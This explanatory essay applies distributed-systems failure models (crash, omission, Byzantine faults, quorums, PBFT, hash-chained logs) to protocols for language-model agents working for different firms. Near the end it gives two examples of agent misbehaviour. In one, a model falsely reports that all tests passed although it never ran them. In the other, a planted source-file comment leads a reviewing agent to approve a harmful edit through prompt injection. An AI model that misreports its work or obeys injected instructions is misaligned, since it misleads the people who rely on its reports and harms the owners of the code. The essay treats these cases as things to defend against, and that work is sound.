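# Crash-stop and Byzantine assumptions in multi-agent protocols with language-model participants

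## Failure models and protocols for agents with different owners

A distributed protocol is a set of rules by which separate computers exchange messages to reach a common result, such as an agreed sequence of edits to a shared file. Machines break, networks lose messages, and operators occasionally cheat. The protocol's designer therefore starts by specifying what a faulty machine may do and how many machines may be faulty at once. These assumptions are called a failure model, and anything the designer proves about the protocol holds only under them. Many of the protocols behind databases and cloud services assume that a faulty machine stops. Other work, dating back to the late 1970s, allows a faulty machine to do anything, including send false messages.

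The choice between these assumptions now arises for software agents built on language models. For example, two companies' coding agents may edit the same repository, with nobody in charge of both. A *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and answers to. A *participant* is an agent that sends and receives protocol messages on a principal's behalf. The *coordinator* is the service that admits participants, puts their messages in one order, checks who is authorised to do what, and keeps the record.

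In the rest of this section, suppose that Firm A and Firm B share a code repository. Each firm has an agent that edits the repository, and the two agents work through a coordinator that Firm A runs on its own servers. Firm B sees the session only through the messages the coordinator sends.

### From stopping to lying

A process is any running program that takes part in a protocol, whether an agent or a coordinator. Under the *crash-stop* model, a process behaves correctly until it halts, and then sends nothing more. Abraham (2019), in *The power of the adversary*, a primer on these models, points out that a process may halt in the middle of sending. For example, Firm A's coordinator might announce an accepted edit to Firm A's agent but crash before announcing it to Firm B's. The two agents would then have different information about the repository, even though the coordinator sent nothing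 false.

The online notes *How do we capture assumptions in a system model for distributed systems?* describe the *crash-recovery* model, in which a process may crash at any moment, lose whatever it held in memory, and resume some time later.

Abraham describes an *omission* fault as one in which an adversary decides whether to drop each message that a process sends or is due to receive. The process runs its program faithfully and has no sign that anything is wrong. A misconfigured firewall in front of the coordinator would have this effect, as would a deliberate filter. If someone at Firm A discards every edit from Firm B's agent before it reaches the coordinator, and the coordinator reports truthfully on everything else, the fault is still only an omission fault.

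Under the *Byzantine* model, a faulty process may do anything, including sending false messages, withholding messages from some recipients but not others, and colluding with other faulty processes. In *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a first-hand history of two protocols from her group at MIT, Liskov (2010) stresses that such a process can look healthy from outside, as when a machine appears to accept a change and then discards the data. This behaviour need not be deliberate. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, list both software errors and malicious attacks as causes.

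Each of these models allows every fault that the milder ones allow. A crash-stop process is a crash-recovery process that never recovers. A process that recovers with its memory intact looks to the other processes like one that missed some messages, which is an omission fault. A Byzantine fault can consist of nothing more than dropped messages.

Treating crash-recovery as an omission fault depends on that intact memory. If a coordinator restarts without its record of approving an edit, it may approve a conflicting one, and omission faults alone cannot make a process contradict itself. Engineers can prevent this by having the process write each promise to disk before sending it. Viewstamped Replication, the older of the two protocols in Liskov's history, instead requires a restarted machine to find out from the other machines what happened while it was down before it takes part again.

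Because the failure models are nested, a protocol that survives f Byzantine faults also survives f faults of any milder kind. Impossibility results for milder faults also apply to more severe ones. Decentralized Thoughts' *Crash Omission Byzantine* (2021) notes that a lower bound for crashes, such as the t + 1 rounds of messages needed for agreement with t faulty processes, also holds for omission and Byzantine faults.

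### What a fault can break

*Equivocation* means telling different recipients different things where the protocol requires one statement. Lamport, Shostak and Pease singled it out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) as a kind of failure that designers often overlook, and their allegory of treacherous generals gave the Byzantine model its name. Suppose Firm A's coordinator tells Firm A's agent that edit 41 is a bug fix by Firm A, and tells Firm B's agent that it is a refactoring by Firm B. Both messages are well formed, so neither agent can find the fault by inspecting its own copy. They have to compare the two. Liskov regards this kind of misbehaviour as the interesting case, because a missing or garbled message is much easier to handle.

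Protocol designers distinguish safety properties, which guarantee that nothing forbidden happens, from liveness properties, which guarantee that something required eventually happens. Barbaraci and Cachin (2026), in *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering*, give one of each for sending a message to a whole group. The safety property, consistency, means that no two correct processes deliver different messages under the same label. The liveness property, totality, means that if one correct process delivers a message, every correct process eventually does. The equivocation over edit 41 violates consistency. A coordinator that crashes after reaching only one agent violates totality, and no further edit goes through until someone restarts it.

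Timing assumptions also determine what a process can infer when no message arrives. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) distinguishes three cases that designers still use. A *synchronous* system has known upper limits on how long a message takes and on how far the processors' speeds can differ. An *asynchronous* system has no such limits. In one of the paper's versions of a *partially synchronous* system, the limits exist but are not known in advance.

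In an asynchronous network, Firm B's agent can never be sure whether a coordinator is dead or just slow. No deterministic protocol can guarantee both safety and progress in such a network, even if the only possible fault is a single crash. Protocols therefore usually guarantee safety unconditionally, but progress only when the network delivers messages promptly enough. The citation for the 2007 Dijkstra Prize credits Dwork and colleagues with helping to establish that this is possible. Castro and Liskov's protocol takes this approach, with no timing assumption for safety and, for progress, only the assumption that message delays do not keep growing faster than time passes.

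### Why lying costs more machines than stopping

A session with one coordinator depends on a single machine. The standard remedy is replication, in which several machines, called replicas, each hold the record and decide together what goes into it. A *quorum* is a set of replicas large enough for their joint approval to count as a decision. The number of replicas a designer needs follows from how quorums overlap.

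Let n be the number of members that vote, and let at most f of them be faulty. Up to f members may never answer, so a protocol that waits for more than n − f approvals may wait forever. A quorum can therefore have at most n − f members. Now take two quorums of that size, one of which approves a decision X while the other approves a conflicting decision Y. Together they have 2(n − f) places, with only n members to fill them, so at least

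2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

members sit in both.

If members can only crash, a single shared member is enough. It has already approved X, and if it responds to a request about Y, it is still running and therefore follows the rules and refuses. The condition is n − 2f ≥ 1, or equivalently n > 2f.

If members can lie, as many as f of the shared members may tell one quorum they approve X and the other that they approve Y. The overlap must then contain at least f + 1 members, so n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n > 3f.

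With one fault and three replicas P, Q and R, a quorum has two members. P and Q approve Firm A's bug fix as edit 41. Q and R then receive a request to approve Firm B's refactoring as edit 41. If Q can only crash, it either refuses or is silent, and the second approval fails. If Q is Byzantine and approves both edits, both approvals succeed and the repository has two histories. The designer could require all three approvals, but then one silent replica would stop all work. Adding a fourth replica S raises the quorum to three. The quorums {P, Q, R} and {Q, R, S} share Q and R. Only one of these can be faulty, and the other refuses the second edit, so it cannot reach a quorum.

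Liskov derives the same minimum group sizes, 2f + 1 and 3f + 1, for the two protocols in her history. Barbaraci and Cachin define a Byzantine quorum as any set of more than (n + f)/2 processes, so any two quorums share at least one correct process. The correct processes can form a quorum without the faulty ones exactly when n > 3f, which again gives a minimum group size of 3f + 1.

Lamport and colleagues had reached the same result with a different argument. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three generals is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying about a loyal commander, or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, and since he must obey a loyal commander, he attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant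 2 retreats if his own order was to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things when the commander is the traitor.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants sends the order he received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true values, which form a majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three values and so reach the same result.

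Under the right conditions, digital signatures make the extra machines unnecessary, because a lieutenant can show the order he received. Lamport and colleagues prove that with unforgeable signed messages the generals can cope with any number of traitors. But their proof also assumes that a general can detect the absence of a message, which requires a limit on delays. Castro and Liskov's protocol uses signatures and still needs 3f + 1 replicas, because it has to work in an asynchronous network. The number of machines needed also depends on the task. Decentralized Thoughts describes the Dolev–Strong protocol, a signature-based method for synchronous networks that tolerates any f < n, and explains that this relaxes the requirement that replicas of a service can prove their agreement. So n > 3f is the right figure for a replicated record on an ordinary network, but not for every agreement problem.

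Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently. They say that when attackers are present, this requires different implementations of the service and the operating system, different root passwords and different administrators. Four replicas on Firm A's servers would survive one broken disk, but they would not protect Firm B if Firm A turned dishonest, because Firm A could corrupt all four. Splitting the replicas evenly between the two firms would not help either, because a dishonest firm would control two of them, and a group of four tolerates only one faulty replica. By the n > 3f rule, protection against one dishonest organisation requires four organisations that each run a replica, so Firm A and Firm B would need two more.

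Only the replicas vote, so only they count towards n. The agents are clients of the service, and Castro and Liskov's safety guarantee holds however many clients are faulty, even if they collude with faulty replicas. The guarantee covers consistency, meaning that everyone honest sees the same operations in the same order. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client with write access can still fill a shared file with garbage. Their defence is access control, which limits what each client may touch and lets an administrator revoke access later.

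### MPAC and its stated assumptions

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) specifies the Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol, a draft protocol for agents with different owners. The version described here is 0.1.13, from April 2026. The protocol addresses a gap left by two existing standards, the Model Context Protocol, which governs how one agent calls outside tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which governs how one orchestrating agent hands out work. According to the paper, both assume a single principal who owns and trusts every agent involved. A session is multi-principal when at least two independent principals have agents in it and none of them has authority over the others' agents. No principal then has the final say by default, so they have to agree in advance how to resolve disagreements.

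In their main demonstration, the agents of two engineers on one team, Alice and Bob, edit a small web application. The following version adapts the example to the two firms.

Each agent first sends a HELLO message, and until it does, the coordinator rejects its other messages. The reply lists the session's rules and the agent's roles. An agent can ask to be an arbiter, who may settle disputes, but the coordinator grants only the roles that the session's policy allows.

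The agents then announce their planned work as intents. Each intent states an objective, the resources the work will touch, a priority and an expiry time. Firm A's agent announces that it will change two files to fix a bug in how login tokens expire. Firm B's agent announces that it will remove duplicated login code from those two files and a third. The coordinator compares the declared files, finds the overlap and sends both agents a conflict report. Each agent replies by acknowledging, accepting or disputing the report. A dispute can go up to an arbiter. If the conflict is not resolved in time, the coordinator freezes the contested files, and nobody can change them until the conflict ends.

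A commit is the message that declares an executed change. It carries two *state references*, which are hashes of the affected files' contents before and after the edit. If Firm A's agent commits first, the "before" hash in Firm B's commit no longer matches the repository. The coordinator rejects the commit as stale, and Firm B's agent must redo its work on the new files. In Qian and colleagues' run, which used Anthropic's Claude for both agents, both agents independently put the security fix first, and the refactoring followed after a stale commit was rejected.

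MPAC has two models for executing changes. In the post-commit model, an agent changes the files and then reports the change. In the pre-commit model, the agent proposes a change, the coordinator authorises it, and the agent makes the edit and then sends the commit. Qian and colleagues recommend pre-commit for work between organisations, so the two firms use it here.

All messages that change the shared state pass through a single coordinator, which orders them using a logical clock, a counter of events. If the coordinator becomes unreachable, the participants must stop changing the shared state until the coordinator recovers. Qian and colleagues compare this arrangement to single-leader replication, in which one machine sets the order of changes and the others follow it.

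MPAC has three security profiles for admission. *Open* requires no credential and suits tests within a team. *Authenticated* requires a credential, such as an access token or a certificate chain, and the coordinator must reject duplicate messages and messages with timestamps outside a set window (five minutes is recommended). *Verified* also requires that the coordinator be able to check the credential with its issuer, and that nobody can become arbiter just by claiming the role. Firm A and Firm B use *verified*, the strictest profile.

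Qian and colleagues state their assumptions in the paper's limitations section. They assume that the coordinator is well-behaved, meaning crash-stop and not Byzantine, and that participants follow the protocol except in explicit tests of its enforcement. They write that the verified profile and their adversarial tests only partially address a fully adversarial setting, in which a participant tries to lie about state, forge the causal order of events or evade authority checks. They leave a rigorous threat model to future work. They also name signature verification and trust binding across organisational boundaries as open gaps. *Trust binding* means the verifiable link from a cryptographic key to an agent, to the organisation behind that agent, and to what the agent is allowed to do. Elsewhere in the paper, they place key management, the issuing of identities and trust binding outside the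 protocol's scope.

This list is candid, but it fits poorly with the paper's opening, where Qian and colleagues write that agents of different principals may have incentives to misreport state, and that a protocol for them must withstand adversarial participants as well as buggy ones. The 66 adversarial tests in the two reference implementations partly address that requirement. They cover senders who skip the HELLO step, participants who appoint themselves arbiter, attempts to edit despite a freeze, and resolutions from people without the authority to resolve. In every category the paper lists, however, a correct coordinator does the checking, and none includes a coordinator that equivocates, reorders edits or invents them.

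In the terms of the quorum argument, MPAC has n = 1. If its only coordinator crashes, the session pauses until it recovers, and if the coordinator sends false information, there is no second vote to check it against. This may be sensible for Alice and Bob, who work on one team and presumably trust whoever runs its servers. But Firm B depends on a service that belongs to the other party in any dispute, and that service decides whether Firm B's commits are stale, who holds which role and what the record contains.

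### The language model and its harness

The failure models above treat a participant as one process, but an agent built on a language model has two parts that can fail separately. The model reads files and messages and produces text, such as a plan, a patch, or an answer to a conflict report. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that formats its output as protocol messages, signs them, sends them, and checks what comes back.

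Like other programs, a harness can crash halfway through an edit, lose a message, or send one twice after a timeout. An attacker who takes over the harness and its signing key controls a Byzantine participant. Engineers can test a harness against the specification message by message. Qian and colleagues did this by having their Python and TypeScript implementations exchange 14 messages and comparing the formats.

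A model can instead fail by misreading a function, overlooking a caller in another file, or conceding a dispute that its principal would have fought. The harness then puts the bad judgement in a valid message and signs it. This is a semantic fault, meaning that the message follows every rule of the protocol but its content is wrong.

The designer has to decide field by field where the boundary runs. For example, if the model writes the hash in a commit's state reference as part of its text output, a mistake by the model becomes a false claim about the repository under Firm B's signature. The harness can prevent such errors in the hash by computing it from the file on disk. The reasons an agent gives in a conflict have to come from the model, since no ordinary program could write them.

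Qian and colleagues rely on this division, though they do not use the word "harness". They note that language models are stochastic, so the course of a negotiation can differ from run to run. Their claims about message types, state machines and the structure of conflicts do not depend on this variation, because they concern the part of the system that ordinary software controls. The claims do not address the quality of the judgements that pass through it.

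The division also limits what an engineer can replicate. The protocols in Liskov and in Castro and Liskov require replicated operations to be deterministic, so that replicas that start in the same state and execute the same operations in the same order end in the same state. If each replica put the same question to a language model, the answers could differ, and honest replicas would then end in different states without any fault. File systems have a smaller version of this problem, because every replica that timestamps a file reads a slightly different clock. In the Harp file system, which Liskov's group built, the primary (the replica in charge of the order) computed the result once and sent it to the others with the request. An agent system can similarly run the model once, at the participant, and have the replicas store its output as fixed data. Replication then protects the record of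 what the model wrote but does not change the quality of the judgement behind it.

The two-firm example therefore has five parts to distinguish: a model and a harness at each firm, and the coordinator between them. The coordinator here contains no language model, although MPAC would permit one. It detects conflicts by comparing sets of files, as the reference implementations do. Firm B can inspect its own model and harness, but it has only the messages it receives as evidence about the other three parts, all of which Firm A operates.

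## What it means to assume a well-behaved coordinator

Qian and colleagues assume that the coordinator is well-behaved, meaning that it does each of its jobs correctly until it crashes. The table lists those jobs and what the assumption implies for each.

| Power | What the coordinator does in MPAC | What "well-behaved" promises |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Checks credentials and grants roles | It applies one role policy to everyone and invents no participants |
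| Ordering | Puts commits, resolutions and takeovers of abandoned work in one sequence | Every participant receives the same sequence |
| Authorising | Reviews proposed changes before anyone makes them | It answers every proposal and decides by the session's rules |
| Conflict reports | Compares declared files and reports overlaps | It reports every overlap to everyone involved and makes none up |
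| Authority checks | Accepts a resolution only from someone entitled to make it | It holds Firm A's people to the same test as Firm B's |
| Logging | Keeps the audit log and periodic snapshots of the state | It records every accepted message once and never edits the record |

In the Python implementation, the party that hosts a session also holds the files. In the example on its PyPI page, *mpac-protocol*, the host starts a coordinator on its own machine and points it at a directory, and the coordinator loads the directory's text files into memory. Firm B's agent therefore gets a file and its hash from the same program. The agent can check that the two match, but a coordinator that serves a false file can also serve the matching hash. By default, the package also requires no credentials and lets agents report changes after making them, so the two firms would have to turn on the stricter settings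 themselves.

### Recovering from a crash

MPAC specifies in some detail what happens when an honest coordinator crashes. If the coordinator stops after edit 40, MPAC suspends edits until the coordinator recovers. Meanwhile, the agents may keep reading and planning, but they have no guarantee that their view of the repository is current.

On restart, the coordinator loads its latest snapshot and replays the later log entries, which restores the state after edit 40. It then raises its *epoch* from, say, 4 to 5. The epoch is a number that identifies one continuous run of the coordinator. The coordinator sends the new epoch to each agent that reconnects and rejects messages that carry the old one. Without the epoch, it could accept a delayed message from before the crash and place it among the events that happened after the crash.

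If Firm B's agent broke the rule and edited a file during the outage, its reported state will not match the recovered one. The coordinator then sends a divergence error, and the people with authority over the session have to resolve the mismatch. Qian and colleagues rule out an automatic merge because nobody could say afterwards which principal was responsible for the result.

The coordinator must also keep its record of processed messages through a crash. Otherwise, someone who captured a message before the crash could resend it afterwards, and the restarted coordinator would treat it as new. MPAC stores this record in the snapshot, and the adversarial tests check that the coordinator still rejects a duplicate after a restart. An agent that reconnects gets a new identifier, so messages left over from its crashed instance cannot pass as current ones.

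All of this depends on an accurate snapshot and log. The divergence check treats the coordinator's copy as the standard, which is reasonable after an honest crash, but it means any participant whose files differ is presumed to be at fault.

### Two coordinators at once

A coordinator that has stopped responding may only be slow. Suppose its machine freezes for two minutes and Firm A's operations team, thinking it has crashed, starts a replacement from the latest snapshot in epoch 5. The first machine then resumes in epoch 4, with no record of the replacement. Firm A's agent has reconnected to the replacement, but Firm B's agent is still connected to the original, and the two coordinators accept different edits as edit 41.

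Epoch numbers help only agents that have seen the higher number. Firm A's agent would reject a message from epoch 4, but Firm B's agent would accept it because it has not seen epoch 5. If each replacement adds one to the epoch in its snapshot, two replacements started from the same snapshot would also both claim epoch 5.

Viewstamped Replication, the crash-tolerant protocol in Liskov's history, uses votes to handle this. Its equivalent of an epoch is a *view*, the period when one replica serves as primary. A replica whose view number is 5 discards messages from view 4 and replies with the current number. More importantly, the old primary cannot commit anything alone. In a group of three, it needs an acknowledgement from one other replica, and a new view starts only when two replicas take part in the change. If the other two have moved to view 5, no replica is left to acknowledge the old primary's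 requests. View 5 also cannot have two primaries, because a fixed rotation determines the primary from the view number.

MPAC's coordinator needs no acknowledgement, so a stale coordinator can keep accepting edits on its own. A separate file store could refuse writes from an old epoch, but in the Python package each coordinator keeps the files in its own memory. Qian and colleagues implemented the epoch check and tested recovery from a snapshot. They did not test two coordinators running at once, and they leave handover to future work.

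Language models make timeouts harder to set. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a protocol in which a central authority grants an agent the exclusive right to edit a shared document, for 30 seconds by default. If the agent has not committed its edit by then, the authority treats it as crashed and returns to the last committed version. On throttled cloud machines, where responses could take more than 20 seconds, Parakhin saw the timer cancel valid edits because the model had not finished writing. A timeout could likewise cause a working MPAC coordinator to be treated as crashed if it used a language model to detect conflicts, which MPAC allows.

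### What a lying coordinator can do

Now suppose Firm A, or an intruder on its servers, makes the coordinator lie. Firm B may be able to notice some of these lies but not prove them to anyone else.

The coordinator could show the two firms different histories, as with the two versions of edit 41. The "before" and "after" hashes can chain correctly in both histories, so checking them does not reveal the deception. Firm B can detect it immediately by comparing its latest hash with an honest participant's. But if Firm A is responsible for the deception, its agent can repeat whatever hash Firm B was given. The comparison works when an intruder has deceived both firms, or when a third firm has an agent in the session.

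Reordering is harder to catch. Suppose both agents submit an edit to the same version of a file, and Firm B's arrives first. The coordinator puts Firm A's edit first and rejects Firm B's as stale. The rejection is correct given that order. Firm B knows when it sent its edit but not when Firm A's arrived, so it has no evidence of the reordering. The coordinator may not even have broken a rule, because the MPAC paper requires a single order without explaining how to choose between edits that arrive close together. Firm B can expose a reordering only if the new order contradicts a record it already has, such as an earlier message listing its edit as number 41.

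If the coordinator discards Firm B's objection to a conflict report, the log may show a resolution that nobody opposed. Firm B will notice when it sees the resolution and can produce its own signed copy of the objection, but the copy only proves that Firm B wrote it. Firm A can say that the objection never arrived. The coordinator could also record an acceptance that Firm B never sent. MPAC checks an agent's credential when the agent joins, but signature verification is still a gap in the protocol, so Firm B may be unable to prove that a later message in its name is forged.

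Selective authorisation can look like ordinary delay. The coordinator approves Firm A's proposals within a second and leaves Firm B's waiting. When MPAC's coordinator rejects an operation, it gives a reason, such as a stale hash or a frozen file, which Firm B can often check against its own records, but a delay comes with no reason. To detect the bias, Firm B would have to compare its waiting times with Firm A's, which it sees only through the coordinator. Role requests have a similar weakness. The coordinator silently drops any role that the policy does not allow, so Firm B needs its own copy of the policy to tell whether a refusal was legitimate.

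False conflict reports are easier to check. If Firm B's harness has received Firm A's intents, it can repeat the coordinator's comparison of declared files. It could not reliably repeat the comparison if the coordinator used a language model to make it.

Finally, Firm A could change an old log entry so that Firm B appears to have approved an edit that later caused an outage. Firm B can detect the change if it kept the original messages, but if the coordinator never signed them, an outsider can't tell which record is correct. Firm A could also misuse the recovery procedure by restarting the coordinator from an edited snapshot. Firm B's correct copy would then fail to match, and the coordinator would report Firm B's agent for divergence.

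### Four replicas with four owners

Replication can take many of these powers away from Firm A. Suppose Firms A, B, C and D each run one replica, which is enough to tolerate one dishonest firm. Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, also has a primary. Suppose the primary is Firm A's replica, and Firm B's agent sends it a signed request to commit the refactoring.

In the *pre-prepare* phase, the primary assigns the request number 41 and sends the number and a hash of the request to the other three replicas. Each replica checks the signatures and refuses the proposal if it has already accepted a different request as number 41 in the same view.

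In the *prepare* phase, each replica that accepts the proposal sends a prepare message to all the others. A replica considers the request prepared when it holds the request, the primary's proposal and two matching prepare messages, one of which may be its own. Suppose Firm A's primary tells Firm B that number 41 is the refactoring, but tells Firms C and D that it is the bug fix. C and D then have two matching prepare messages for the bug fix, while Firm B has only its own for the refactoring and cannot prepare it. Two honest replicas can therefore never prepare different requests under the same number in one view.

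In the *commit* phase, each replica that has prepared the request sends a commit message to all the others. A replica executes the request once it has three matching commit messages, including its own, and has executed all lower-numbered requests. It then sends the result directly to Firm B's agent, which waits for two matching replies because at most one replica can be faulty.

The commit phase is necessary because the group may replace the primary halfway through. Three commit messages mean that at least two honest replicas have prepared the request. A new primary has to present signed reports from three of the four replicas, including itself, on what they had prepared. Any three replicas include at least one of those two honest ones, so the new primary cannot quietly drop the request or give its number to another request.

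If Firm A's primary ignores the request, Firm B's agent sends it to all four replicas. The other three forward it to the primary and start timers. If the timers run out, these replicas move to a new view, and the next replica in the rotation becomes the primary. Firm A cannot remove an honest primary this way on its own, because at least two replicas must request a view change.

PBFT thus prevents the two histories, and it stops Firm A from rewriting the shared record or blocking an objection indefinitely. But it does not guarantee a fair order. Backups do not check which request arrived first during the pre-prepare phase, so a dishonest primary can still put Firm A's edit ahead of Firm B's, as long as it handles both before the timers run out.

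The protocol needs a lot of messages. With four replicas, one edit takes 3 pre-prepare, 9 prepare and 12 commit messages, 24 in all. With n replicas the total is

(n − 1) + (n − 1)² + n(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1),

so seven replicas need 84. Later designs avoid the all-to-all exchanges in Castro and Liskov's prepare and commit phases by using threshold signatures, which combine the approvals of a quorum into one signature. The replicas then communicate only with the leader, and the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of replicas.

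Speed is probably not the main obstacle for agents. In Castro and Liskov's benchmark, their replicated file system was only 3% slower than a standard one, although the test involved no faults and the software did not yet include view changes. Language models are also slow. In Qian and colleagues' single benchmark run, three agents spent a combined 57 seconds waiting for the model and 3 seconds on coordination, so a few more network round trips would make little difference.

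Privacy is a more serious problem. Each replica must be able to read the data to execute requests, and Castro and Liskov note that a faulty replica can leak it. Firms C and D would be there to protect Firm B from Firm A, but they could also read both firms' code.

Castro and Liskov also made the system faster by replacing most signatures with message authentication codes, which two machines compute from a shared secret. These codes are about a thousand times faster to produce than signatures, but they cannot prove to a third party who sent a message. If Firm A and Firm B might end up in court, they will want signatures on the edits and approvals.

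### Logs that expose a lie

Another remedy takes fewer resources. It keeps the single coordinator but forces it to leave evidence if it alters the log. The coordinator includes in each log entry a hash of the previous entry, so the hash of the newest entry, called the *head*, depends on every earlier entry. The coordinator signs each new head along with its entry number and sends it to the participants. If Firm A later changes entry 12, the hashes of that entry and all later ones change too, and the log no longer produces the heads that Firm B has kept. Firm B can show anyone the altered log and a signed head as evidence.

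A coordinator that keeps two histories has to sign two different heads for the same entry number. The two signed heads prove that it lied, but someone has to obtain both. SUNDR, a network file system for untrusted servers that Jinyuan Li and colleagues described in 2004, makes such a split hard to maintain. Each user's signed update covers the history that user has seen, so after the server has shown two users different histories, it cannot pass a later update from one to the other without exposing the split. This property is called *fork consistency*. The server has to permanently withhold each user's later updates from the other, and the users can discover the fork by comparing histories over any other channel, such as email.

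Proving that a message was dropped requires a different kind of evidence. If the coordinator never records Firm B's objection, the log is still a valid chain and comparing heads would not reveal the omission, so Firm B needs a signed receipt. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses such receipts. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. If Firm B had such a promise for its objection, the promise and the incomplete log would together prove that the coordinator broke its promise. A coordinator that intends to drop the objection can refuse to issue the receipt. Firm B would then know that something was wrong and could stop work or contact Firm A's managers, but it could not rule out a network failure.

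*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) combines several of these measures in a draft protocol for workspaces that people and agents share. Its coordinator has much the same powers as MPAC's. Shahid, Suttie and Black write that this coordinator is "not a trust-free oracle" and that minimal deployments simply trust it. Optional extensions add participants' signatures and receipts from an outside log. A message also carries the hash of the current head, and the coordinator must reject the message if the head has moved on. This makes old messages hard to replay, but if two agents send at the same moment, one of them has to try again.

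Shahid and colleagues also consider what a compromised coordinator could do. It cannot forge messages from participants who sign their own, and it cannot rewrite the history without breaking the hash links. They describe suppression as detectable because the sender keeps a record, but the sender cannot convince anyone else without a receipt. They acknowledge that a coordinator can still equivocate if it alone signs receipts, and they propose an outside log whose witnesses the coordinator does not control.

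CHAP has no Byzantine agreement protocol, so two coordinators that lose contact with each other can extend the same history in different ways. The hashes show the split, but people have to decide which chain to keep.

Depositing heads with an outside service is known as *anchoring*. It would be especially useful to Firm B, which cannot rely on Firm A's agent for an honest comparison. If the deposited head matches Firm B's own, Firm A cannot later present a different history as the official one. The service receives only a hash, so it does not see the code as Firms C and D would. But Firm B has to check the deposits, and it has no protection between them. If the coordinator deposits a head every hour, it could maintain two histories for most of an hour before anyone could notice. The outside service must also not show different heads to different people, which is why Shahid and colleagues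 want independent witnesses.

Logs and anchors do not prevent any of these lies. By the time Firm B has its proof, its agent may have built a week's work on a false history. Logs and anchors also do little about favouritism, because a log can be consistent even if Firm A always goes first.

### When one trusted coordinator is enough

Some designs assume even more than MPAC does. Parakhin assumes that the authority never crashes or loses contact while the protocol runs, and that all writes to a document go through it. Parakhin reports checking the protocol with a program that explores its possible states, about 2,400 of them for three agents, and finding none in which two agents held modified copies at once. The model has variables for the document's version and each agent's copy but none for the authority, so the result does not cover an authority that crashes or sends false information.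 This limit is reasonable for Parakhin's purpose, which is to avoid repeatedly sending unchanged documents to agents under one orchestrator.

The same reasoning applies to MPAC's two teammates, Alice and Bob. Whoever administers their team's server can probably change the repository anyway, so a dishonest coordinator would give that person little extra power. If the coordinator makes a mistake, the team can restore an earlier version from version control. In another of Qian and colleagues' demonstrations, three agents plan a family holiday, which doesn't justify asking four households to run replicas.

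According to Harvard's course notes *PBFT*, full Byzantine tolerance adds so much overhead that a targeted fix is usually better where one exists. A checksum for corrupted messages is one example. Replication also doesn't automatically protect against software bugs, because four copies of one faulty coordinator could all make the same mistake. Early versions of MPAC's specification contained errors that took several rounds of audit to find. Castro and Liskov's advice to use different implementations is relevant here, and MPAC does at least have two that its developers wrote independently.

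The simple assumption is harder to defend for Firm A and Firm B, because the firm that runs the coordinator is also a party to any dispute, and some mistakes are hard to reverse, such as a leaked password or a faulty release that customers have already installed. They could start with a single coordinator that signs its log heads and issues receipts, and have Firm B check the heads against an outside anchor. This adds a few hashes and signatures per edit and would let Firm B prove many of the lies that matter in a contract dispute. Four replicas make more sense for actions the firms cannot undo, because proof would come too late.

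## Whether a language-model agent counts as a protocol-following participant

MPAC also assumes that participants follow the protocol, except in the tests that check whether the coordinator catches violations. For an ordinary program, an engineer can check this assumption by comparing the code with the specification. For an agent built on a language model, the assumption combines several claims, some about the harness and others about the model, and any one of them can be false even if the rest are true.

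### What the assumption includes

Suppose Firm A proposes an edit, and Firm B's agent must say whether it objects. The table splits the assumption that the agent follows the protocol into six premises.

| Premise | What Firm B's harness can do | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | Check each message against the protocol's schema and refuse to send a malformed one | The wording of free-text fields |
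| Correct identity | Hold the signing key and sign only messages that pass its checks | Nothing, as long as the model cannot reach the key |
| No equivocation | Record every signed statement and refuse to sign a conflicting one | Contradictions between passages of free text |
| Timely reply | Send an abstention when the deadline arrives | Whether there is a real answer by then |
| Truthful content | Compute hashes, file lists and test results itself | Reasons, summaries and anything else no program can check |
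| Sound judgement | Run tests and other mechanical checks on the edit | Whether the edit is a good idea |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists three ways in which language-model agents depart from the assumptions of classical coordination theory. An agent's output is a random sample, messages between agents have no formal types, and meaning can drift over several exchanges even when no single message is obviously wrong. A harness that uses MPAC largely fixes the missing types, because MPAC messages have defined fields, but it can do little about drift in the text inside those fields.

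Suppose the harness sends Firm B's answer, receives no acknowledgement, and asks the model the same question again. Because the model's output is random, it may answer differently, and if the harness signs that answer too, Firm B has equivocated without anyone intending it. The harness can avoid this by saving the first answer to disk before sending it and resending the saved copy after a timeout.

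The middle column of the table assumes that Firm B's harness works and that Firm B wants it to work. Firm A can check the format of the messages it receives but cannot inspect the software that produced them, so it has to trust Firm B for most of the protections in that column.

### Four failures

The simplest failure is an outage. If the company that hosts Firm B's model goes offline, the harness either abstains or sends nothing. Firm B has made no false statement, so this is a crash or omission fault, which the classical models handle well. They handle an outage less well if the harness silently switches to a weaker backup model, because Firm B keeps responding but its answers are more likely to be wrong.

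Suppose the model writes that all 212 tests passed, although it never ran them. The message is well formed, signed, consistent and on time, but false. The agent broke the protocol if the rules require a sender to run the tests before committing, though no recipient can tell this from the message. If the rules only provide a comment field, the agent followed them, and the false claim is a semantic fault. A harness that runs the tests itself and fills in the result prevents the false report in both cases.

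Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read while doing its job, is harder to classify. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) traces every attack on agents' tool use in the surveyed papers to the same weakness, which is that the agent takes whatever its tools return into its planning without any label marking the text as untrusted. Chu sorted the papers alone, so the claim that every attack shares this weakness deserves some caution. In the two-firm session, an attacker might add a comment to a source file instructing reviewers to approve all changes to the login code, and Firm B's agent might then read it and approve a harmful edit.

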